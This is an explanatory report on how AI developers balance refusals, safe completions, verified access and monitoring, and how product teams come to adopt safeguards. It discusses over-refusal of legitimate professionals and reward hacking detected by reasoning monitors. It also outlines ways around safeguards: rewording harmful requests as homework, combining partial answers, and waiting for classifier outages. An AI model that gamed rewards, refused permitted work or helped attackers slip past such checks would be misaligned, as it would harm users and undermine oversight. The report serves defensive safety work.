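When the same answer could help a virologist or an attacker, a deployer has two alternatives to refusing both. It can train the model to give a less dangerous answer, or it can check who its users are and loosen the safeguards for some of them. OpenAI has run large experiments on the first approach. The evidence on the second consists mostly of the companies' own terms and complaints from users who couldn't get access.

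### One question and three answers

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's models a pyrotechnics question in which the user asks for the electrical specifications of a circuit that will reliably ignite a small charge from 25 metres away. Someone preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb might need this information.

When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for the figures needed to ignite a pyrogen remotely, it answered in full, with calculations and recommended components. When they asked for the same figures more bluntly, beginning "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", it replied only that it couldn't help. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge a request and then either comply or refuse, and only the second request sounded malicious. An attacker can exploit this kind of training by making a question sound like physics homework,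 while a technician who words the same question carelessly can be refused.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained differently, gave partial help. It declined to give the figures, explained why, and referred the user to fireworks safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and certified firing systems. It also offered to draft a checklist for the supplier, or a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

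OpenAI calls this approach safe completion. The answer was safer than o3's full help and more useful than o3's refusal, but a licensed technician probably already knows about the standards and would still lack the figures. Partial help is more useful to people who only want to understand something. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a user who asks which strategies work best for car thieves can get a broad overview of well-known methods, which is probably all a worried car owner needs.

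OpenAI's earlier policy depended on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one depends on "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A user's stated intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information it would otherwise give.

### How safe-completion training works

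OpenAI built the method on deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3, teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Researchers give a reasoning model a prompt and the policy, then record its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the remaining prompts and train the model on the recorded reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

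In deliberative alignment, the model decides whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goals in another way, such as by suggesting a safe alternative. These invented scores show how the reward might work for the fireworks question:

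| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit design | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General advice with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so it receives no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal also receives little reward, which pushes the model toward help it can safely give.

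Multiplying the scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit, though. The slightly too detailed answer scores highest in this example, so the model would learn to break the policy a little. OpenAI says it wants models to follow the policy strictly, but whether they do will depend on how much the grader lowers the score for small violations.

### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is closer to what users experience but less informative about the training method, because GPT-5 Thinking is also a more capable model.

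OpenAI tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the answers. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

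The graders also scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised this score by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on the benign and dual-use prompts that legitimate users mostly send. Even the larger gain can reflect a small change in the answers, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and an answer with general safety advice 2. A model can therefore gain a point just by adding some advice to every refusal.

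Human reviewers found a clearer benefit. OpenAI recruited them to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly without knowing what its safety policy required.

| Model | Answers that reviewers rated safe | Pairs in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

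The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the model it was compared with and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

This is good evidence that safe completions are better than bare refusals for ordinary traffic. It is much weaker evidence about determined attackers, who could ask for many high-level answers and combine them. Partial answers give these attackers more material than refusals do, so a deployer that adopts safe completions needs account monitoring more.

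A more cautious option is to improve the refusal without changing when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. That would help a user who could reach the same goal another way, but not the fireworks technician.

### When the right answer depends on who is asking

A deployer that wants to give the technician the figures but withhold them from a bomber has to know which of them is asking. Anyone can type that they are licensed, so the permission has to come from the account.

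Verified access also changes what red-teamers have to test. Working exploit code might be the right answer for an approved security tester but a serious failure if an unapproved user receives it. An automated attacker that ran each prompt once and counted every exploit as a failure would give a misleading result. It would have to run each prompt under different permissions, checking that unapproved users can't persuade the model to treat them as approved and that approved users get the help they were promised.

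OpenAI already tightens its safeguards for higher-risk accounts. It gives them Astra's stricter refusal boundary and has widened the context that its monitors consider for those accounts, so that the monitors can catch abuse spread over several conversations.

### Who can get looser safeguards

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security testing. Anthropic has separate programmes for security teams, critical infrastructure and life scientists. The table gives the terms as of late November 2026, except for Project Glasswing's, which date from August.

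| Programme | Who can get in | What the company checks | What loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Identity or business details, and intended use | Cyber refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Separate eligibility, and enforced single sign-on | Cyber refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
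| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Whether they do legitimate work on systems they may protect | Blocks on high-risk dual-use cyber work |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Organisations that protect critical software and infrastructure | Strict security controls | Some safeguards on Mythos models |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Vetting developed with the US government | Biology safeguards, including access to Mythos 5.2 |

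Daybreak's terms are quite restrictive even after approval. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and users who sign in to the coding agent through ChatGPT must also switch it on. Companies can use it only for their own security work, not in products for customers. Organisations applying for the original programme also had to accept OpenAI's legal terms, which made their application answers part of the contract.

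Blue only slightly loosens safeguards on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained for Red customers, answered 95.0%.

Blue made so little difference because it removed the classifiers around the model but not the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. A deployer can switch off a classifier for one account, but loosening trained behaviour requires a second model or a second trained boundary. The test covered only the most sensitive requests, so Blue may still help a lot with ordinary defensive work such as analysing malware.

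The gap also shows how much depends on the checks for Red. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. A security tester might use it to show a client how an intruder could take over staff accounts, but a thief could use it to steal those accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped and the other models refused.

Anthropic started with a small group that it chose itself, launching Project Glasswing in April 2026 with partners including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, on top of the original 50 or so. The Cyber Verification Program is open to applications and suits companies such as Escape, whose whole business is building offensive security tools. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude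 Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply to use the company's most capable model.

Biologists waited longer than security staff for verified access. In August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme. The programme was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). OpenAI also has a biology programme, which requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, according to its *Trusted access for biology research*. An earlier OpenAI scheme, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, accepts only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction"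 for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Giving people the results without the model

A deployer can sometimes help people who don't qualify for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. The company therefore lets business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask Mythos to write exploits for these flaws. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products on similar terms. OpenAI, by contrast, has a rule against using Daybreak in products for customers.

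This arrangement fits the most common defensive need very well, because most organisations want their software fixed and don't care which model does it. It is less useful to researchers who need to exploit a flaw to confirm it is real. An attacker who uploaded somebody else's code would learn where its weaknesses were. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, so the tool's safety depends partly on enforcing that limit.

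### Monitoring approved users and protecting their privacy

Approved customers are still subject to some safeguards. OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak users and enforce its usage policies, and even Red customers may have some requests blocked. It also warns that models with looser safeguards carry more risk of both misuse and misalignment. Checking a customer's identity doesn't stop an AI agent from attacking the wrong system, so OpenAI encourages customers to have a separate reviewer approve the agent's riskier actions.

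Anthropic's 30-day retention rule was a significant change for businesses that had arranged for the company to keep nothing. It made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that software that discards each exchange right after checking it will miss misuse split across sessions and accounts. Many customers agreed but couldn't let an outside company hold legally privileged documents or confidential financial information.

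Anthropic worked on a compromise with more than 100 of these customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software looks for misuse and signs of stolen credentials over a rolling period and sends alerts to the customer, without any Anthropic employee having to read the conversations.

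In return, customers have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The design works well if an outsider has stolen an employee's login, since the employer wants to stop the thief, but less well if the people who receive the alerts are the ones misusing the model.

Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention, and in late November it was letting some Cyber Verification Program customers do the same with Mythos 5.2. This leaves a gap, because Anthropic itself says that monitoring without stored records is not sufficient. The customers may well be trustworthy, but they have some of the loosest cyber safeguards Anthropic offers, which makes a stolen account especially valuable.

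### Stolen and shared accounts

Account security can matter as much as the original check. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 1,000 applicants is an attacker, and the check turns away 95% of attackers and 10% of legitimate applicants. About 1 in 18,000 approved accounts then belongs to an attacker. If thieves have taken over even 1 in 5,000 approved accounts, stolen accounts outnumber accounts approved for attackers by more than three to one, and a stricter check on applicants would do little to prevent the thefts.

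Anthropic says that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials, but it doesn't say how many cases there were or whether any of the accounts had looser safeguards.

OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, with a deadline that it moved from 1 September to 1 October 2026. They must also turn on the stricter account protections described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. These disable passwords and email recovery, and require users to sign in more often. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also blocks API requests by default unless they come from network addresses the customer has listed.

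These measures make it much harder to steal an account remotely. They don't stop someone from lending an account to a colleague, and a physical key offers little protection once an attacker controls the computer where the user is signed in. Deployers still need to watch for sudden changes in how people use approved accounts.

### Who gets left out

Verified access is meant to reduce over-refusal, but it can also mean that users are refused when they apply for access rather than when they make a request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Independent researchers have fewer ways around these refusals than large companies because they can't apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

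Rejected applicants have little recourse. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. It has since begun to offer some people another attempt, but its support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. A company has some reason to keep those checks secret, since an impostor could use the details to prepare, but secrecy also prevents honest applicants from identifying and correcting mistakes.

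OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process removed access from some Daybreak Blue users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of success. In a forum post titled *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them reports losing access after more than a month and then failing the new check. Another user, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, reports passing the identity check but being rejected by OpenAI, although Anthropic's programme had approved them instantly. A third user, whose work account couldn't use the required security settings, reports in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that OpenAI rejected the personal account its support staff had suggested.

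These are unconfirmed reports from people with a reason to complain, so they show how the process can fail but not how often. The companies' figures don't show how often it fails either. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but we would also need the number of applicants to calculate an approval rate. To show whether verification works for small and foreign users, a company would have to publish approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation.

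More accurate default safeguards help people who can't get verified. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now lets all users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A small company no longer needs special permission to check its own code for vulnerabilities.

### The power to choose

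Verified access also lets a few companies decide who may use an important capability. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem, a test that a bank can pass more easily than a student. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell its models. They were sensible choices because many people depend on their software, but outsiders can't tell how much the business relationships influenced the selection.

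Governments can also influence who gets access. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to US organisations that the government had approved, while other partners in the US and abroad waited. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan among the countries that had joined Glasswing that month. Defenders in those countries could lose access because of a US government decision they had no part in.

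The companies reply that the alternatives are worse. Anthropic says restricting its model gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got anything similar, and that its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It is also offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. OpenAI says it wants trusted defenders everywhere to have these capabilities, and that access should depend on who is using a model and how.

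Giving defenders a head start is a good reason to restrict access temporarily. This reason gets weaker as comparable models become widely available, because attackers can then use those models and the restrictions mostly burden defenders. The developer's power over applicants is easier to accept if the developer explains its decisions, lets applicants appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, and reviews the restrictions whenever a comparable model is released.

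### Matching the approach to the harm and the user

| Approach | Harm it suits | Users it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | Severe harms that even general advice could assist | People who can reach their goal another way | Professionals may get nothing they need |
| Partial answer | Harms that depend on operational detail | Students, journalists and the general public | Attackers can combine many partial answers |
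| Results without direct access to the model | Harms that require steering the model, such as writing exploits | Organisations that want their software fixed | A list of flaws can also help an attacker |
| Verified access for individuals | Serious but limited harms that monitoring can detect | Independent security researchers | Stolen accounts and mistaken rejections |
| Verified access for organisations | Severe harms that need skill or equipment | Security companies and research institutions | Small and foreign organisations may not qualify |
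| Access for selected partners | Potentially catastrophic harms from a new capability | Operators of critical infrastructure | Companies and governments choose who benefits |

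## Getting product teams to adopt a safeguard

Safety staff can choose the right approach to a harm and still fail to get it into the product, because another team runs the product and is responsible for how well it works. Most of what outsiders know about overcoming this obstacle comes from interviews with people at the laboratories, who know the work first-hand but are describing their own employers and seldom give figures.

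### What product teams answer for

A product team has to keep its product fast, affordable, reliable and popular, and launch new versions on time. A safeguard that works well in research can make any of these harder.

A check slows responses most when it has to finish before the user sees anything. Chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it. If the model takes 20 seconds to write an answer and a classifier has to read all of it before any is shown, the user looks at a blank screen for 20 seconds.

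A safeguard's running costs grow with traffic. If a product spends $50 million a year on computing, a check that raises that spending by 10% costs $5 million a year.

A safeguard's effect on reliability is easy to overlook. Suppose a product is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If every answer must pass a classifier that is also down 0.1% of the time, and the two fail independently, total downtime roughly doubles to 86 minutes. The team can avoid the extra downtime by letting answers through unchecked when the classifier is down, but then an attacker can bypass the safeguard by waiting for an outage.

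User satisfaction suffers when a safeguard blocks harmless requests. The product team sees these blocks in ratings, complaints and cancelled subscriptions.

Launch dates also limit the time for testing. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that companies try to release a finished model as soon as they can. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Tests that must finish before launch therefore have to be quick. His team can ask for more time, but not an unlimited amount.

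A change meant to improve safety can also unexpectedly make a model worse in other ways. Shah estimates that Gemini, Google's main model, has to satisfy about 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages, and a safety change can damage any of them. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, because they can make only a few safety changes at a time. Someone proposing a change should spell out what to do and why it won't hurt anything else. Shah's explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to make a change, and outsiders can't check which requirement stopped which safeguard.

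### Routes to adoption

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's work on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model want to know whether a technique solves a problem they care about, what it damages, what it costs to run and how hard it is to build in. The table lists eight ways to meet or get round these four concerns.

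| Route | Obstacle it removes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a problem the product team has | Low priority | Testimony |
| Lower the running cost | Computing bills and delay | Costs measured, effect on adoption not |
| Write code that fits existing systems | Engineers' time | Testimony |
| Run a trial on live traffic | Fear of blocking real users | Refusals measured, effect on adoption not |
| Agree on measures of harm and false positives | Arguments over whether it works | Testimony and interview studies |
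| Name an owner after launch | Neglect and unanswered complaints | Interview studies, indirectly |
| Set a formal launch gate | Launch pressure | Testimony |
| Get an executive decision | Deadlock between teams | Testimony |

Safety staff can more easily persuade a product team to adopt a safeguard when it also fixes something that annoys customers. Nanda's example is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Customers don't want a coding model that cheats on its tests, so the product team has its own reason to install the monitor. Once it is running, safety staff can ask for it to check for more dangerous behaviour too, which is a much smaller request than asking for a new system.

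Product and safety problems also overlap. In *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a Google podcast episode about running models in production, Ferreira, a technical lead on Gemini safety, asks whether sycophancy is a safety problem or a quality problem. He finds the line hard to draw. A sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was arguably both kinds of problem.

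Many safeguards that no one would oppose won't get built for a long time unless a safety team makes it happen. Nanda once assumed that if a change would make money, somebody at the company would already be working on it. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because staff are busy and nobody has the job of looking across the whole company for missing safeguards.

Lower running costs are the easiest improvement to measure. Anthropic's published figures show that its weapons classifiers became far cheaper to run, but not how much the savings influenced the people who approved the new system.

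A safeguard can be hard to install even if it needs almost no extra computing. In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with internal states altered so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Nanda imagines using the same method to make Gemini more ethical. The extra computing would be tiny, but engineers would have to change complicated, highly optimised software that many other teams use, and each of those teams would have to check whether the change affected its own product. Product teams object much less to a classifier that only reads the model's finished text.

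Activation probes have the same difficulty. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call them "quite a complex change in production" because they affect many parts of the infrastructure. Kramár and colleagues compared probes mainly by accuracy and computing cost, and their tests did not account for the work of making this change.

Safety teams can do much of the work themselves. Nanda says it is far easier to get busy engineers to accept finished code than to write it. According to a summary by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the bottleneck on Nanda's colleague Shah's team has moved from ideas to implementation, so the team now needs more software engineers relative to researchers.

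Some fixes can also ship sooner than others. According to Ferreira, even a small round of extra training takes weeks, mostly because staff have to design it, prepare data and deploy the result. A block on the exact wording of a known jailbreak is very quick to add, but a slight rewording gets around the block. Google has developed methods in between, which take a few hours to train and a few more to deploy. A safeguards team could therefore offer a crude block on the first day and replace it later, provided someone is responsible for removing it.

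A trial on live traffic shows a product team how a safeguard would affect the team's users. Nanda says researchers often forget to check how frequently a monitor would trigger on ordinary requests. A shadow deployment measures this directly. Anthropic's trial of its newer weapons classifiers is a good example to follow.

The safeguards and product teams have to agree on how to measure a safeguard's effects before they see the results. If a classifier flags very few requests overall but many from one profession, the safeguards team could honestly call it a success while the product team honestly calls it a disaster. If they agree in advance to report both rates, with a limit for each, they are less likely to choose the one that suits them. Shah and Farquhar say that even approximate measurements of difficult concepts can let people make decisions that would otherwise need a specialist.

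Someone has to keep watching those numbers after launch. Barnes, a product manager who works on Gemini safety, recommends tracking how often each filter triggers and reading a sample of the flagged cases. If the rate jumps from 5% to 10%, something has probably changed. An alert for such a jump is only useful if a particular person has to respond to it. The safeguards team is usually best placed to own the classifier's accuracy, and the product team to own the notice that users see. The two teams should agree in advance who may loosen the threshold outside working hours.

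A formal launch gate can overcome the pressure to ship, because the product team can't launch until it has dealt with the problem. Shah says that before every launch, Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as inciting violence or helping someone write a suicide note, and won't release a model with sufficiently bad results. He is less keen on tying tests of dangerous capabilities to launch dates. Since capabilities tend to grow fairly smoothly, he thinks a company can test periodically and leave a safety buffer below its danger threshold.

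Nanda says company frameworks can also get people working on safeguards earlier, by creating "managed crises". When a model reaches a warning level, people start this work with some of the urgency of a real incident, as happened after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for cyberattacks. Shah and Farquhar likewise credit Google DeepMind's framework with helping to get probes into production. Their account supports Nanda's but isn't independent, since all three work for the same company and Shah is Nanda's manager.

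If the teams still disagree, they can take the question to an executive. Shah's team only advises and can't veto a launch. When he sees a problem, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend against launching, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule her. Having a former head of safety in charge of part of the product probably helps, because she understands the consequences of a delay and is hard to dismiss as an outsider.

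Safety staff can use this route only occasionally. Nanda wants his colleagues to say when a danger is exaggerated, so that executives will listen to them about real ones. Evidence may also persuade people more than argument does. Shah recalls an unpublished internal survey in which Google DeepMind's researchers said what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. This result is only suggestive, since he was describing the survey from memory.

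### What studies of practitioners found

Researchers outside the companies have found some of the same obstacles. Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their companies acted on AI harms mainly in response to bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Employees often did this work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and it counted for little under the usual performance measures.

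Sanna Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), drew on 25 interviews to study people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their goals were hard to quantify, while their colleagues were rewarded based on metrics. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and they took personal risks when they raised objections.

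Ali and colleagues' findings closely fit three of the routes. A launch gate gives safety a place in the schedule, shared measures make it visible, and ownership tied to a job title survives a reorganisation better than an arrangement based on friendship. But both studies were small and covered ethics work in general, much of it about fairness and done before companies had products like ChatGPT. They can show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is at frontier developers in 2026.

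A larger survey suggests that more staff won't be enough. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the software company Credo AI, covered more than 670 people in 45 countries. About 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, though the true share is probably lower, since people who do this work are more likely to answer such a survey. About half of the professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, where they can write a policy but many will need someone else to change the product.

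None of this research tested whether a particular route gets more safeguards adopted. A company could start to find out by recording each proposed safeguard, the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and whether it was still running a year later. These records would also include failures, which people seldom describe in interviews.

### Safety work that also helps the product

These routes favour safeguards that are cheap and popular. Suppose a safety team proposes both a classifier that reduces spam and security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model. The security costs far more, slows down researchers and does nothing that users would notice. Almost every route in the table helps the classifier get adopted, while only a launch gate or an executive decision is likely to get the security built. A team that judges itself by how many safeguards it ships will gradually stop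 proposing expensive ones.

Nanda argues that safety aims to have models do what people want, so he expects good safety techniques to improve the product as well. He doesn't think that makes the work suspect. He thinks people should ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances AI in general. Otherwise, they might reject a method of catching deception because customers also dislike being deceived.

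Nanda argues that a safety team is useful even for profitable safety work that a company might do anyway, because without one, companies tend to fix problems late and in a hurry. The standard fix is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. This often works, but he expects it to fail for deception. A safety team can spend months developing a better method before the problem becomes urgent.

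Holden Karnofsky defends cheap safeguards because other companies are more likely to copy them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he compared them to campaigns for cage-free eggs. Campaigners asked companies for a fairly cheap change, and once a few pledged to make it, many others followed. He guessed that companies had kept about half of their pledges, perhaps more, and called the campaigns the most successful programme of the foundation he used to run. He acknowledges that he is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

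The comparison also shows the limits of Karnofsky's approach. Companies accepted cage-free eggs because they were cheap, and hens in cage-free barns can still live badly. Karnofsky accepts this and says the goal is to make the situation better rather than good. He also says he sees no way to reduce the risks from AI to a low level unless governments play an important part.

Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on safety budgets, still thinks a few employees could prevent a good deal of harm from misaligned AI by installing techniques that take few resources. But he has become less enthusiastic about this strategy and relatively more interested in pressing companies to make larger sacrifices. He warns that this pressure could be wasted on "safety theater", meaning measures that look good but do little.

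Shah doubts that public promises are the way to apply it, since a company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient. He would prefer outside auditors with enough access and knowledge to judge what a company is really doing. Auditors can be wrong too, but they can consider evidence that emerged after a promise was written.

Companies do sometimes adopt safeguards that require a lot of resources, as OpenAI did with its new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. A safety team can prepare for such moments by keeping detailed plans for measures the company has turned down, including estimates of the resources each would need. This extends Nanda's argument for early preparation to these more demanding safeguards. The team can then keep shipping less demanding ones without forgetting the rest.

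### Pressure from laws, customers, insurers and incidents

Laws can change a product team's choices by requiring a safeguard. Most laws aimed at frontier developers instead require a process and let the company choose the safeguard.

| Law or code | Main requirements | Does it prescribe a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | No, the developer chooses |
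| EU code of practice for those models | Write and follow a risk framework, with appropriate safeguards | No, but it gives examples such as filtering and staged access |
| EU AI Act, for AI-generated media | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Yes, though not one technique |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties to SB 53 | No |
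| California's SB 243, for companion chatbots | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, refer users to crisis services and remind known minors to take breaks | Yes, in part |

The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. In a meeting about priorities, a safety team can usefully argue that the company has to deal with the risk somehow and that regulators consider filtering a normal way to do so, even though the law doesn't require a particular classifier.

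A process requirement is stronger when the company has made a specific commitment in writing. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework commits the company to testing its classifiers before each launch, the product team can't treat those tests as optional. But this also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Google's caution about what it promises in public, which Shah considers a sign of trustworthiness, could also keep its framework vague.

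Prescribing a safeguard makes it harder for product teams to avoid, but also harder to improve. A companion chatbot's product team can't drop the reminders required by SB 243 to raise engagement. It also has to keep sending them even if it finds something that protects teenagers better. Shah thinks fixed rules are generally weak because companies either find ways around them or face very high costs. That seems too pessimistic about simple measures such as crisis-line referrals, which are cheap to provide and easy to check. The argument is more convincing for weapons classifiers, because a rule written today could require a technique that attackers defeat next month.

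Customers can make a safeguard easier or harder to adopt. Some of Anthropic's business customers helped it design monitoring they could accept, but customers also complain about blocks, and a security company may choose whichever model refuses least. A sales team can therefore support one safeguard and oppose another.

Insurers have so far done more to limit their own exposure than to specify safeguards. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harms caused by generative AI. A company whose policy has such an exclusion would pay more of the damages itself, so it has more reason to prevent harm, but the exclusion doesn't specify which safeguards to use. Many cyber insurers already expect customers to use multi-factor login, and insurers could similarly ask for a tested filter or a limit on what an agent can access.

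Product teams often adopt safeguards fastest after an incident, because they then have an example of the harm rather than only an estimate. Incidents also distort priorities, as Rakova and colleagues' interviews suggest. A company may adopt the safeguard that would have stopped the last incident, even if a different one would prevent more harm.

### Companies that build on another firm's model

A company that builds on another firm's model has fewer options but knows more about its users. Ferreira gives the example of a hospital, whose staff may need detailed answers about medical procedures that a model shouldn't give to children playing a game. The developer of a general-purpose model can't easily set one boundary that suits both.

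On Google's podcast, Barnes suggests that these companies start with written instructions that tell the model what counts as safe in their product, then add filters. A company can reuse an existing content filter or ask a second language model whether an answer breaks the company's rules. It can update either almost immediately. He also recommends running a short set of tests for the worst likely failures every time something changes.

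Some companies can go further by training an open model themselves. Ferreira warns that this quickly becomes expensive to maintain, because the company has to repeat the work whenever it moves to a new model. For most products, instructions and filters will be the better investment.

Even these simple layers can interfere with each other. A production system may combine instructions from several teams with documents, search results and the user's history. Barnes says companies often don't realise how complicated this text has become and may accidentally tell the model to do two opposite things. Staff investigating a strange refusal therefore need to see everything the model received, not just the user's question.

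They still can't see the developer's classifier scores or thresholds, the model's internal states, or what changed in the last update unless the developer reveals them. The table shows how this affects a harmless request that goes unanswered.

| Cause | What the company can see | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own filter | The score and the rule | The company, often within hours |
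| The company's own instructions | Their full text | The company, by editing and retesting them |
| The developer's classifier | An error or notice, if the developer sends one | The developer, though the company may be able to set up fallback or apply for verified access |
| The model's training | An answer that declines to help | The developer, usually in a later version, though clearer instructions may help |

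When an assistant doesn't answer a question, the user will complain to the company whose name is on the product, whatever the cause. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant about the toxic dose of a painkiller and gets no answer. The hospital's support staff can apologise and direct her to a pharmacist. But if the developer's classifier blocked the question, they can't correct the classifier, and the next nurse who asks will have the same problem.

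The company should therefore record the likely cause of each block and any reference number the developer supplies. It should ask the developer, preferably before signing a contract, where to report false positives and how soon to expect a reply. It also needs another way to help the user in the meantime. Large customers can probably negotiate better terms on these points than small ones.

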